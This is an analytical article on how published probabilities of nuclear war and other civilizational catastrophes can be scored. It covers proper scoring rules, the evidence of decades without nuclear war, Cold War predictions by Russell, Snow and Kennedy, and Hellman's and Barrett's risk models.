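# The track record of published estimates of civilizational catastrophe

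## What a catastrophe probability says and how it can be scored

Since 1945 scientists, strategists, government bodies and, more recently, forecasting organisations have published estimates of the chance of a civilizational catastrophe. Some estimates cover one hazard, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid, while others cover everything that might end the human species. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 such claims about 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood…*, a review of the methods behind them. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, without referring directly to a model, data or a formal argument.

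Most of these estimates are hard to check. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, complained that apocalyptic predictions are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". But some forecasts had end dates that have passed, so there is a limited track record. Interpreting it requires knowing which outcome each number refers to, over what period, and how much evidence a period without a catastrophe provides.

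### Which catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but there is no single threshold for "large". *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists two in use: 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage), and the deaths of 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it was a global catastrophe by the first threshold but not by the second.

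Extinction means that all humans die, although some surveys also count a fall of the population below 5,000. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other collapse or loss of potential from which humanity never recovers. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives examples in which people survive, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never returns, or a permanent worldwide dictatorship under which most people live badly. Such a dictatorship might kill fewer than a tenth of humanity, so an existential catastrophe need not meet the threshold for a global catastrophe. A plague that killed a fifth of all people would meet that threshold, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century or two. Some official usage is narrower. A 2022 American law, quoted in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke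 2024), uses "existential risk" only for human extinction.

Estimates vary greatly with the outcome chosen. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions) about the risks of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave 20% to a catastrophe and 6% to extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups therefore differ by a factor of about two on catastrophe and six on extinction. Comparing the specialists' 6% for extinction with the superforecasters' 9% for catastrophe would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were more worried. The choice of outcome also matters within a single hazard. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* estimates about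 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between those two countries.

The outcomes also differ in whether anyone could ever score a forecast of them. After an extinction, nobody would be left to score it. An existential catastrophe short of extinction would be hard to identify at the time. Greaves points out that somebody living just after a totalitarian takeover could not know whether it was permanent. Only forecasts of lesser disasters can be scored both when the disaster happens and when it doesn't.

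### Frequency and degree of belief

A probability can be interpreted as a frequency, which is how often something has happened in a long run of comparable cases, or as a degree of belief, which is the Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian starts with a prior, the view held before looking at the data, and revises it as evidence comes in.

The first approach suits natural hazards, because the geological record contains past eruptions and impacts that can be counted, though the counting still involves judgement. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study that puts the interval between eruptions the size of Toba, a supervolcano that erupted 74,000 years ago, at between 60,000 and 6 million years. There has been no nuclear war since Nagasaki, but almost nobody concludes that the probability of one is zero. An estimate of 1% a year is therefore a statement of belief, however much history went into it. In most sciences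 the choice of prior hardly matters, because there is soon enough data to outweigh it. Beard and colleagues observe that the data on existential hazards are too sparse for this, so the final estimate still depends heavily on the prior.

### From one year to a century

Published forecasts cover ten years, or fifty, or "this century", and comparing them requires a common unit, usually the annual rate. Let p be the chance of the event in one year. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − p, the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times, and so the chance of at least one event is

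P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to 63.4% over a century. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use this example in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) to show two mistakes: adding the annual risks, which gives 100%, and averaging them, which gives 1%. Adding causes little error when the annual risk is small. The engineer Martin Hellman tells students in a 2012 Stanford course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, that 0.1% a year makes roughly 10% in a hundred years, and the exact figure is 9.5%. He advises never asking for "the probability of a nuclear war" without adding "each year".

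Rearranging the formula gives the annual probability p from the probability P over T years: p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) converts the tournament's extinction forecasts this way. For catastrophe, the median specialist's forecast of 20% over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100 is equivalent to 0.29% a year, and the median superforecaster's 9% is equivalent to 0.12%.

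All of this assumes a constant rate and independent years, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. A forecaster who says 20% by 2100 may place most of that probability in the next two decades, in which case the average annual risk is higher than 0.29% during those decades and lower afterward.

Forecasters who are unsure of the annual risk will also overstate the long-run risk if they compound their best guess as though it were a known rate. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal confidence in each. The average is 1%, which compounds to 63% over a century. But the century risk is 9.5% in the first case and 85% in the second, which averages to only 47%.

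### Two ways of scoring

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten should occur. This is a modest standard, because a forecaster who gives every country the average chance of acquiring nuclear weapons may meet it while rating Pakistan and Iceland as equally likely to do so. Testing calibration also requires many cases when the probabilities are low. If a hundred independent events each have a true chance of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens, so seeing none is weak evidence about whether 1% was right.

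A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both. Both are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proved that these two scores are proper and showed that a betting-style score seismologists had been using is in general not.

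| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

If no catastrophe occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by about 0.0001 on the Brier score and by less than 0.01 on the log score. They are practically tied, although one puts the danger ten times higher, and a forecast of zero scores best. When the first questions of the 2022 tournament closed, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) explains that this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

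If the event does happen, the Brier scores are still close, at 0.980 for the 1% forecaster and 0.998 for the 0.1% forecaster, but the log scores differ by 2.3 points. The 0.1% forecaster would need about 254 years without the event to make up that difference in log score.

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argued that meteorologists should drop the Brier score for this reason. In Jewson's example, an event has a true chance of one in ten, one forecaster always says zero, and another always says 25%. The forecaster who says zero gets the better Brier score on average, even though the "impossible" event keeps happening. Jewson proposes using the likelihood instead, which is the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole record and carries the same information as the log score. Jewson claims that the 25% forecast wins on likelihood in every sample, but this is true only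 if the sample contains at least one event. In a sample with no events, the forecast of zero wins on likelihood too, and the only sample available for nuclear war since 1945 is of this kind.

The Brier score works as intended when it rates 0% as closer to 10% than 25% is, because it measures absolute distance. The log score, as Serafini and colleagues put it, takes account of relative differences. These usually matter more for catastrophes, since a tenfold error in the probability of nuclear war should change policy even if both figures look small. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for cataclysms. When they rescored a set of 1997 nuclear war forecasts as if a war had broken out, the forecasters with better real scores did worse than the others, and the reversal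 was sharpest on the log score.

The log score gives an infinite penalty, shown in the table, to a forecast of zero for something that happens. One such forecast permanently ruins a forecaster's average, so people who use the log score tend to put in a floor. Tetlock and colleagues changed every zero to 1%. This is reasonable, but it gives the same score to a person who said "impossible" and a person who said "one in a hundred", whatever happens. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that a log score with a floor at one in a thousand is also no longer proper, meaning that forecasters don't always get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is one in two thousand gets the floor score if the event occurs, whether they report their belief or zero, and scores slightly better with zero if it doesn't. They therefore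 do better to report zero, and many estimates of extinction are low enough for this problem to arise.

### What 81 years without nuclear war prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the annual risk had been 5% all along, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would have been 0.95^81, or about 1.6%. At 1% a year it would have been 44%, and at 0.1% a year 92%.

So the record is strong evidence against the high rates. It is almost sixty times likelier under 0.1% a year than under 5%. Between 1% and 0.1% it hardly decides anything: 92 against 44 is odds of about two to one. Someone who in 1945 thought the two rates equally plausible should now put about two thirds on the lower. Someone who then favoured 1% by ten to one should still favour it by nearly five to one. For the record to favour 0.1% by twenty to one, the quiet would have to last some 330 years.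 (This is the log score again. Each quiet year the 0.1% forecaster gains 0.009 of a point, and 81 of those gains add up to the logarithm of two to one.)

Doctors have a simple rule for limiting the estimated probability of an event that has not yet occurred. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule when colleagues report complication rates of zero. Applied to 81 years, it gives an upper limit of 3.7% a year, which is a poor best guess of the probability itself.

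A best guess needs a prior, and the standard priors disagree here. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared several that statisticians use when they want to assume as little as possible. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, and with 81 quiet years it gives an estimate of 1.2% a year. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.6%. Both priors treat an annual rate above 50% as just as likely as one below it, which nobody believes about nuclear war. Winkler and colleagues would rather analysts choose a prior that reflects their real opinion and defend it. They rework a hypothetical example from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which a new X-ray contrast agent has caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, while a prior based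 on the known risk of the older agent lowers the comparable limit to 0.11%.

How firmly someone holds the prior matters as much as where it is centred. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the blogger Dynomight (2024) started from a probability of 1% a year in 1962 and asked how much the next 62 peaceful years should lower it. It falls to 0.64% if the 1% was a loose guess, but only to 0.99% if it was a confident one. Dynomight thinks only the loose version is sensible for something as complex as world politics, and that seems right, since it is hard to imagine what would justify the confidence. Some writers would discount the peaceful record further because of observer selection, since the worst wars might have left no one alive to observe it.

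### Many forecasts, one history

Suppose fifty specialists each gave a 10% probability to a nuclear war before some date, and the date passes without one. Each forecast can be scored, but all fifty scores depend on the same outcome. If the forecasts had covered fifty separate events, good calibration would mean that about five of them happened. With only one event, the predicted event would have happened for all fifty forecasts or for none, and adding another fifty specialists would not change that. If the specialists had given different probabilities, the scores could rank them on this one outcome, but whoever gave the lowest probability would come first.

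Seismologists can score their forecasts against far more outcomes than catastrophe forecasters can, because they divide a region into cells a tenth of a degree across and check each cell for earthquakes over five years. Even so, Serafini and colleagues put a confidence interval around the difference between two models' scores and decline to name a winner when the interval is too wide. By that standard, a comparison of nuclear war forecasts would hardly ever produce a winner.

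Asking more questions adds less information than it would if the forecasts were independent. A ten-year forecast and a twenty-five-year forecast made on the same day share their first ten years. One large war could turn nuclear and cause both famine and economic collapse, so forecasts of these three events are not separate tests. The forecasters are not independent either. Beard and colleagues note that researchers often run their surveys at conferences, among people from close-knit communities who have heard each other's estimates. The forecasts whose deadlines have passed also mostly cover the same few decades. Tetlock and colleagues, whose questions ran from 1988 to 2022, acknowledge the sceptics' complaint that they asked easy questions "in a placid period of history".

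One proposed remedy is to count near misses, incidents that could have led to catastrophe but did not. This would give analysts more than one outcome to work with, but someone would have to judge how close each incident came to catastrophe.

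## Cold War predictions of nuclear war

Hardly any of the people who made famous Cold War predictions of nuclear war gave a probability. They used words such as "certainty" or "most unlikely", or asked the public to choose between disaster and reform. The historian Francis Gavin (2020) writes in *How Dangerous?* that a nuclear third world war already seemed all but inevitable by 1947.

The political scientist John Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, collected many of these predictions and concluded that people had been exaggerating the danger for some seventy years. Whether the collection proves this depends on what each person claimed. An unconditional prediction with a deadline was wrong if the deadline passed without a nuclear war, but a prediction that war would come unless something changed can't be scored if that change happened. Some of the statements were pleas for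 a policy rather than predictions, so they can't be scored either.

### Russell's three outcomes

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote about the atomic bomb in August 1945, before the Second World War had ended. His article, reproduced by McMaster University (2019), warned that either everyone would perish or people would have to acquire "some slight degree of common sense". He gave no date, so the prediction could not be proved wrong.

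Five years later Russell made a more exact prediction in his essay *The Future of Mankind*, part of a collection published in London in 1950 and in New York in 1951, according to Hutchinson's *Index to Russell's Unpopular Essays*. He predicted that one of three things would happen before the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs": human life would end, and perhaps all life with it; the population would fall catastrophically and the survivors would return to barbarism; or a single government would unite the world and hold a monopoly of all the major weapons.

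The century ended without any of the three outcomes on Russell's list. His only defence is that he allowed for something "quite unforeseeable", and that allowance was small. If it left a 5% chance for everything outside his list, his log score is a poor 3.0. UnHerd (2021) asked whether it was really unforeseeable in 1950 that people would muddle through. That was the most obvious possibility, since several rival governments with large armies already shared the world and might have gone on doing so. Russell campaigned for world government, and his list supported that cause by making the other two outcomes catastrophes.

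The writer Jonathan Schell made the same kind of either-or prediction in 1982. As Mueller quotes him, humanity would either "sink into the final coma" or rise up and rid the earth of nuclear weapons. Neither has happened, but Schell set no deadline.

### Snow's certainty

The novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow gave a far more precise warning in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, an address to an American audience that Mueller dates to 1960. Snow began with what he thought every physical scientist knew. The first point was that plutonium is fairly easy to make, so a dozen or more countries could arm themselves within about six years. The second was that if enough countries make enough bombs, some will blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness".

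Snow then described two paths. The nuclear powers could accept limits on their weapons, starting with an agreement to stop testing, and the world would face "a finite risk". Without such an agreement, the arms race would speed up and other countries would join it. China and several others would have a stock of nuclear bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called this second path a certainty and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

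Mueller quotes Snow's word "certainty" but omits the condition Snow attached, which affects how the forecast is scored. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In *The President's News Conference* of 12 September, Kennedy (1963) said that more than 90 governments had signed it. A lenient scorer could therefore say that the treaty voided Snow's forecast after three years.

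That seems too lenient, because the treaty allowed underground tests, the superpowers went on building weapons, and France and China refused to sign. This is much closer to the path Snow thought would end in disaster than to the one he recommended. On that reading, he was right that China would have the bomb within six years, since it tested one in October 1964. He was wrong about "several other states", because only five countries had tested a bomb by 1966, and four of them had done so before he spoke. He was also wrong about the explosions. By 1970 no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident, and no country had used one in war since Nagasaki.

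If "certainty" means 100%, Snow gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an infinite penalty on the log score. If his probability is capped at 99%, he gets 0.98 and 4.6. If he was speaking for effect and meant "about 90%", he gets 0.81 and 2.3, which are still poor. Snow had remarked that even the best-informed people always overestimate how long a country needs to build a bomb, but he underestimated it for nearly every country he had in mind.

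Two other predictions are too vague for this treatment. Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who founded the Hudson Institute, thought it "most unlikely", as quoted by Mueller, that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades. The superpowers later signed several agreements to control their race, so Kahn's condition arguably never held, and "live with" could mean almost anything. In a passage on the Hudson Institute's website, Kahn expected small wars and accidents to create pressure for reform, and perhaps a fairly peaceful way out of "virtual anarchy", so he did not assume that the first explosion would end the world. He was openly impatient with prophecy in his last book, *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* (Kahn, 1984). It lists a dozen assertions that he wanted out of the debate, and the first is that mankind could redeem itself only by halting the arms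 race.

According to Mueller, Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. This is one of the hardest forecasts of the period to prove wrong, though it sounds like the boldest, because it has no deadline and a war at any time would confirm it. The 47 years since then without such a war haven't quite refuted it.

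### How many nuclear powers

Forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb are easier to check because the countries can be counted. In a televised debate on 13 October 1960, Kennedy said there were "indications, because of new inventions", that ten, fifteen or twenty nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of the next presidential term in 1964 (Kennedy 1960, *Debate with Richard Nixon in New York and Los Angeles*). At the end of 1964, five countries had tested a weapon, half of Kennedy's lowest figure.

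Kennedy's listeners had good reason to think he meant countries with bombs, because he was talking about the control of weapons and named China among the newcomers. His forecast could be defended if "capacity" meant only the ability to build a bomb, since many industrial countries could have built one and chose not to. According to a 1962 article in New Left Review, Snow made a forecast of this kind, that 12 countries would be able to make fissionable material by 1965.

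At a press conference on 21 March 1963, Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful", and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). In two and a half years, he had moved the date for ten countries from 1964 to 1970 and changed "will" to "may". The new forecast was also too high. Gavin counts eight countries that have built the bomb since the United States did, which makes nine in all, still fewer than Kennedy feared for 1970.

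The public also overestimated future Soviet strength. In the 1960 debate Kennedy cited a Gallup Poll taken that February in ten countries. A majority in every country except Greece expected the Soviet Union to lead the world scientifically and militarily in 1970.

| Prediction | Deadline | Exception or condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1950: extinction, barbarism or world government | End of the century | "Unless something quite unforeseeable occurs" | None of the three |
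| Snow, 1960: some bombs go off | Ten years at most | No agreement on tests | Partial test ban in 1963; no such explosion |
| Kennedy, 1960: 10 to 20 nations with a nuclear capacity | End of 1964 | None | Five had tested a weapon |
| Kennedy, 1963: perhaps 10 nuclear powers, later 15 or 20 | 1970 and 1975 | "Unless we are successful" | Fewer than 10 at both dates |
| Kahn: world "most unlikely" to live with the arms race | "Decades" | The race is uncontrolled | Too vague to score |
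| Morgenthau, 1979: strategic nuclear war | None | None | No war so far |

### Kennedy's odds and the Doomsday Clock

The best-known estimate from the Cold War is President Kennedy's. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) that Kennedy had put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at "somewhere between one-in-three and even". Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, first published the figure in a 1965 biography, after Kennedy's death. According to Sorensen, Kennedy told him after the crisis that these were the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war. Later writers often changed this to "nuclear war", which is a natural assumption but not quite the same event.

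Kennedy's odds don't belong in a record of forecasts, because he gave them after the crisis had ended peacefully and no later event could show whether he was right. He may have remembered the danger as greater than it had felt, as people do after a narrow escape, and a president who has just avoided a war has some reason to think it was close. He may equally have put the odds too low, since Gavin reports that declassified documents show many Cold War crises were more dangerous than people thought. His estimate still deserves weight as testimony from somebody in a very good position to judge.

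Publishing the odds during the Cuban Missile Crisis wouldn't have helped much in judging their accuracy. If Kennedy had announced a one in three chance of war and a rival forecaster had said one in a hundred, the peaceful outcome would have favoured the rival's estimate by only about three to two.

The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947, looks more like a continuous forecast. A panel of experts now judges how close humanity is to destroying itself with its own technology and expresses this as minutes or seconds to midnight. The Clock started at seven minutes and was furthest from midnight in 1991, at seventeen minutes. In January 2026 the panel set it to 85 seconds, the closest so far.

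No rule turns these minutes into a probability, and the Clock covers no stated period, so a year without a catastrophe isn't evidence for or against any setting. The settings also can't be read as a scale of danger. The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the missile crisis of October 1962. It next changed in 1963, when the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, who decided the setting in those years, moved it back to twelve minutes after the test ban. If time to midnight measured danger, the world of 2026 would be about five times as dangerous as it was during the missile crisis. The panel warns about the general direction of events, and since 2007 it has also taken climate change into account, so recent settings cover a different set of dangers from those of the Cold War.

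### What governments expected

Officials made forecasts too, mostly in secret. The historian Matthew Connelly and nine co-authors studied the American forecasts in the *American Historical Review* in 2012, and Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013) summarizes their findings. They judged the record poor, with errors in both directions. American intelligence badly underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build its first bomb, and decades later it failed to imagine that the Cold War might end.

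After the Soviet test of 1949, analysts tried to name the "moment of maximum danger", when Soviet leaders would feel strong enough for a surprise attack. Many strategists thought communist ideology made such an attack nearly inevitable. The Korean War surprised the Central Intelligence Agency twice in 1950, and officials brought the date forward. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, put it eight months away. His forecast was about Soviet strength and temptation, so the absence of an attack doesn't strictly refute it. Scholars who later worked in the Soviet archives found no plans for a surprise attack on the United States, and Soviet officials had expected the Americans to strike first.

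Planners had no nuclear war to study, so they ran computer simulations, and in the Kennedy years officials played out crises against one another. After a game about Berlin, the Americans realized that they would not go to war over the city, given the damage the Soviets could do in return. "It's very hard to get a war started," one of them wrote. This was some evidence for a lower probability of nuclear war, although players who know they are in a game may be calmer than leaders in a real crisis.

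The forecasters' budgets also depended on their results, which makes them a poor source of probabilities even if every calculation was honest. Early war games suggested that Soviet missiles would destroy American bombers on the ground. In 1960 the Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, won responsibility for the national nuclear war plan. It then ran simulations and found new weaknesses in the Navy's carriers and missile submarines, which strengthened the case for buying more bombers.

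### Was it alarmism?

For decades experts warned of surprise attacks, accidental wars, runaway proliferation and nuclear terrorism, and none of these disasters has happened. Mueller thinks it more likely that the experts overstated the risks than that humanity has been astonishingly lucky. In his view, leaders had already learned from the Second World War to avoid another, and Moscow hoped to spread communism by revolution and subversion, not by invading Western Europe. He adds that the bomb proved expensive and difficult to make, and less useful than countries expected. He also blames the fear of nuclear disaster for an arsenal that cost the United States between 5 and 10 trillion dollars, and for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

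Mueller's evidence about Soviet intentions is stronger than his list of failed prophecies. He chose striking quotations rather than a representative sample, and striking quotations about nuclear weapons are usually frightening. His article does quote a hopeful prediction, Winston Churchill's in 1955 that safety would be "the sturdy child of terror". Nobody has counted how many experts agreed with Churchill and how many with Snow, so the record doesn't establish that alarm was systematic. Some forecasts erred toward complacency, such as those that put the first Soviet bomb too late.

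The decades without nuclear war are strong evidence against annual risks of 5% or more, and so against Snow's prediction, but they are hardly any evidence against a risk of 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting from August 1945 to the end of 1991 without nuclear war was 63%. Since 1% a year is still a serious danger, the absence of war doesn't have to mean either that the world was extraordinarily lucky or that warnings of serious risk were overstated.

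Mueller's critics accept that luck helped prevent nuclear war. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist who answered him in the same magazine, argued that there have been enough near misses to show the risk, and asked why anyone would go on playing Russian roulette. Rees makes the same comparison, saying that a player with one or two bullets in the revolver will probably survive, but that this doesn't make it wise to play. He also quotes Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary during the missile crisis, who said long afterward that Kennedy and the Soviet leader Khrushchev had been "lucky as well as wise".

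These replies show that a peaceful outcome is compatible with a high risk, but not that the risk was high. Showing that would require some way of judging how close each incident came to war, and people have built models for that purpose. The replies do expose a gap in Mueller's argument, because proof that neither side wanted a war lowers the probability of a planned attack much more than that of an accidental one. The archives even give a reason to worry about accidents, since two governments that each expect the other to strike first are likely to believe a false alarm. Gavin adds that the Berlin and Cuban crises would probably never have happened without nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with Mueller's view that the weapons made little difference.

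### Warnings that change the outcome

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster looks afterward like a false alarm. In a 1963 speech reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), Kennedy argued that the test ban treaty would help the nuclear powers stop more countries from getting the bomb, a danger he ranked among "the greatest hazards which man faces in 1963". If such efforts kept the number of nuclear powers down, it would be unfair to count his forecasts as errors.

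Anyone whose prediction failed can make this excuse, so the dates need checking. According to Gavin's archival research, until late 1964 most American policymakers regretted the spread of nuclear weapons but thought they could do little about it. Some, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, suggested giving bombs to friendly countries such as India and Japan. After the Chinese test of October 1964, President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former Pentagon official, what to do. It recommended making nonproliferation a far higher priority and pursuing it by every means short of preventive attack. Johnson personally pushed the change through, and it prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

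Kennedy's 1960 forecast ran to the end of 1964, when this policy had barely begun and the test ban was little more than a year old. Neither could have kept five or more countries from getting the bomb by then, so the forecast was simply wrong. The errors in the 1963 figures for 1970 and 1975 are easier to excuse, because the policy had more time to take effect. Gavin names four countries where Washington went to great lengths to stop the spread of nuclear weapons: France in the 1950s, and Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Only France and Pakistan went on to build them. Pressure probably made some difference, but Mueller's point about cost and difficulty better explains why many countries considered a bomb and never seriously tried to build one.

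The effect on war itself is harder to trace. Mueller concedes that a healthy fear of the weapons led to better safety practices. Connelly and his co-authors go much further, arguing that imagining the future "kept the Cold War cold". Their best example is President Eisenhower, who in 1953 had three teams of experts set out rival long-term strategies. After listening to them for a day, he largely ruled out the preventive war that many strategists favoured, because victory would leave the winner with a large part of the world in ruins.

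Forecasts of nuclear war gave rise to the proposals for preventive war that Eisenhower rejected. When Vandenberg believed the moment of maximum danger was eight months away, he and others talked of attacking the Soviet Union first. Had they prevailed, the prediction of a nuclear war would have helped to cause one and would then have been counted as correct. A fair test of a warning would need the probability of war, with and without the world heeding it, to be written down in advance. Snow came closest to doing this, but he gave a number for only one of his two paths, and the partial test ban left the world somewhere between them.

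## Calculations of nuclear war risk from crises and false alarms

Nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a nuclear war, so several analysts have estimated the annual risk from crises and false alarms, which have been common enough to count. They estimate how often a dangerous incident occurs and multiply by the chance that it would escalate to nuclear war. If a serious crisis occurs once every 50 years on average and one in ten ends in nuclear war, the risk is 2% × 10%, or 0.2% a year.

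Engineers use the same method to estimate risk for machines that have never failed. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman's chapter in a study by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, explains it with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. That month, a tire burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tires failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of other airliners' tires, and more than a tenth of those failures pierced a tank. An analyst could have estimated the probability of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft. The method is harder to apply to nuclear war, because there are no similar cases from which to estimate the missing probabilities.

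### Hellman's chain of four steps

In March 2008 Hellman published what he believed was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He restated it for his students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. The analysis covers only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba.

Between 1960 and 2010, Hellman found three events that could have started a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threats in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe. Three events in 50 years is a rate of 6% a year. Only the first led to a crisis, so he estimated a one-third chance that such an event would lead to one, which puts the risk of a crisis at 2% a year.

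The third step is the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon during the crisis, and here the participants disagreed. Against Kennedy's odds of one in three to even, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of war at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman chose 10% to 50%. He discounted the optimists because they hadn't known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. For the last step, from first use to full-scale war, he again chose 10% to 50%. The whole calculation is

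6% × 1/3 × (10% to 50%) × (10% to 50%) = 0.02% to 0.5% a year

The first two steps contain less evidence than they seem to. Multiplying three events in 50 years by one crisis in three events gives one crisis in 50 years, and the answer would be the same if Hellman had found six events or twenty. The entire 25-fold spread comes from the two steps for which he had to rely on judgement.

Beard and colleagues object that multiplying ranges in this way overstates the uncertainty, since two extreme values will coincide less often than either occurs alone. This is right if the two errors are independent, but someone too pessimistic about the third step may well be too pessimistic about the fourth. Beard and colleagues also accuse Hellman of choosing his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist, and he did give that reason for the fourth step. Kennedy may already have meant full-scale nuclear war, in which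 case the fourth step is unnecessary and the range becomes 0.2% to 1%.

Hellman called his result a lower bound because it left out every cause of war other than the Cuban route, but it is a lower bound only if his guesses about that route are sound. With Bundy's 1% in the third step, the same calculation gives a risk of between 0.002% and 0.01% a year.

Hellman's later estimate, in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), is higher and covers all causes. He put the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year before Russia invaded Ukraine, and possibly as low as a third of that or as high as 3%. He reached this figure by ruling out 10% a year as too high and 0.1% as too low. At 10%, six such wars would be expected in sixty years, and the chance of having none would be one in four hundred. At 0.1%, the expected time before a war would be a thousand years. With a crisis like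 1962's every sixty years or so, the world would have to get through ten to twenty of them in that time, and Hellman thinks each would have more than a 10% chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war.

The argument against 10% is sound, but the one against 0.1% is much weaker. One crisis in sixty years, with a 10% chance of leading to war, gives an annual risk of 0.17%, which is closer to the 0.1% he rejects than to the 1% he accepts. For such crises alone to produce a 1% annual risk, each would need a 60% chance of ending in war. Other routes to war might make up the difference, but the argument would then depend on estimates of their probability.

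Hellman also estimated that while the war in Ukraine lasted, the annual risk of nuclear war was about the same as the risk of dying in one round of Russian roulette, or roughly 17%. At that rate, there would be a 58% chance of three years passing without a nuclear war, so a few years without one are only weak evidence against the estimate.

### A fault tree for false alarms

A government might also launch its missiles because it wrongly believes that the other side has already done so. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated this risk for the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure and works backward through everything that would have to go wrong. Where several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of several routes is enough,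 the analyst adds the rates:

annual rate = sum over alarm types of (alarms per year × chance of each further failure)

The American warning system had three levels. When one set of sensors reported a possible launch, officers held a Missile Display Conference. If a second set confirmed it, they called a Threat Assessment Conference. They would call a Missile Attack Conference, at which the president would decide whether to fire, only if they then had high confidence in the warning. Each year from 1977 to 1983, officers held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences and either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences. No Missile Attack Conference is known to have taken place.

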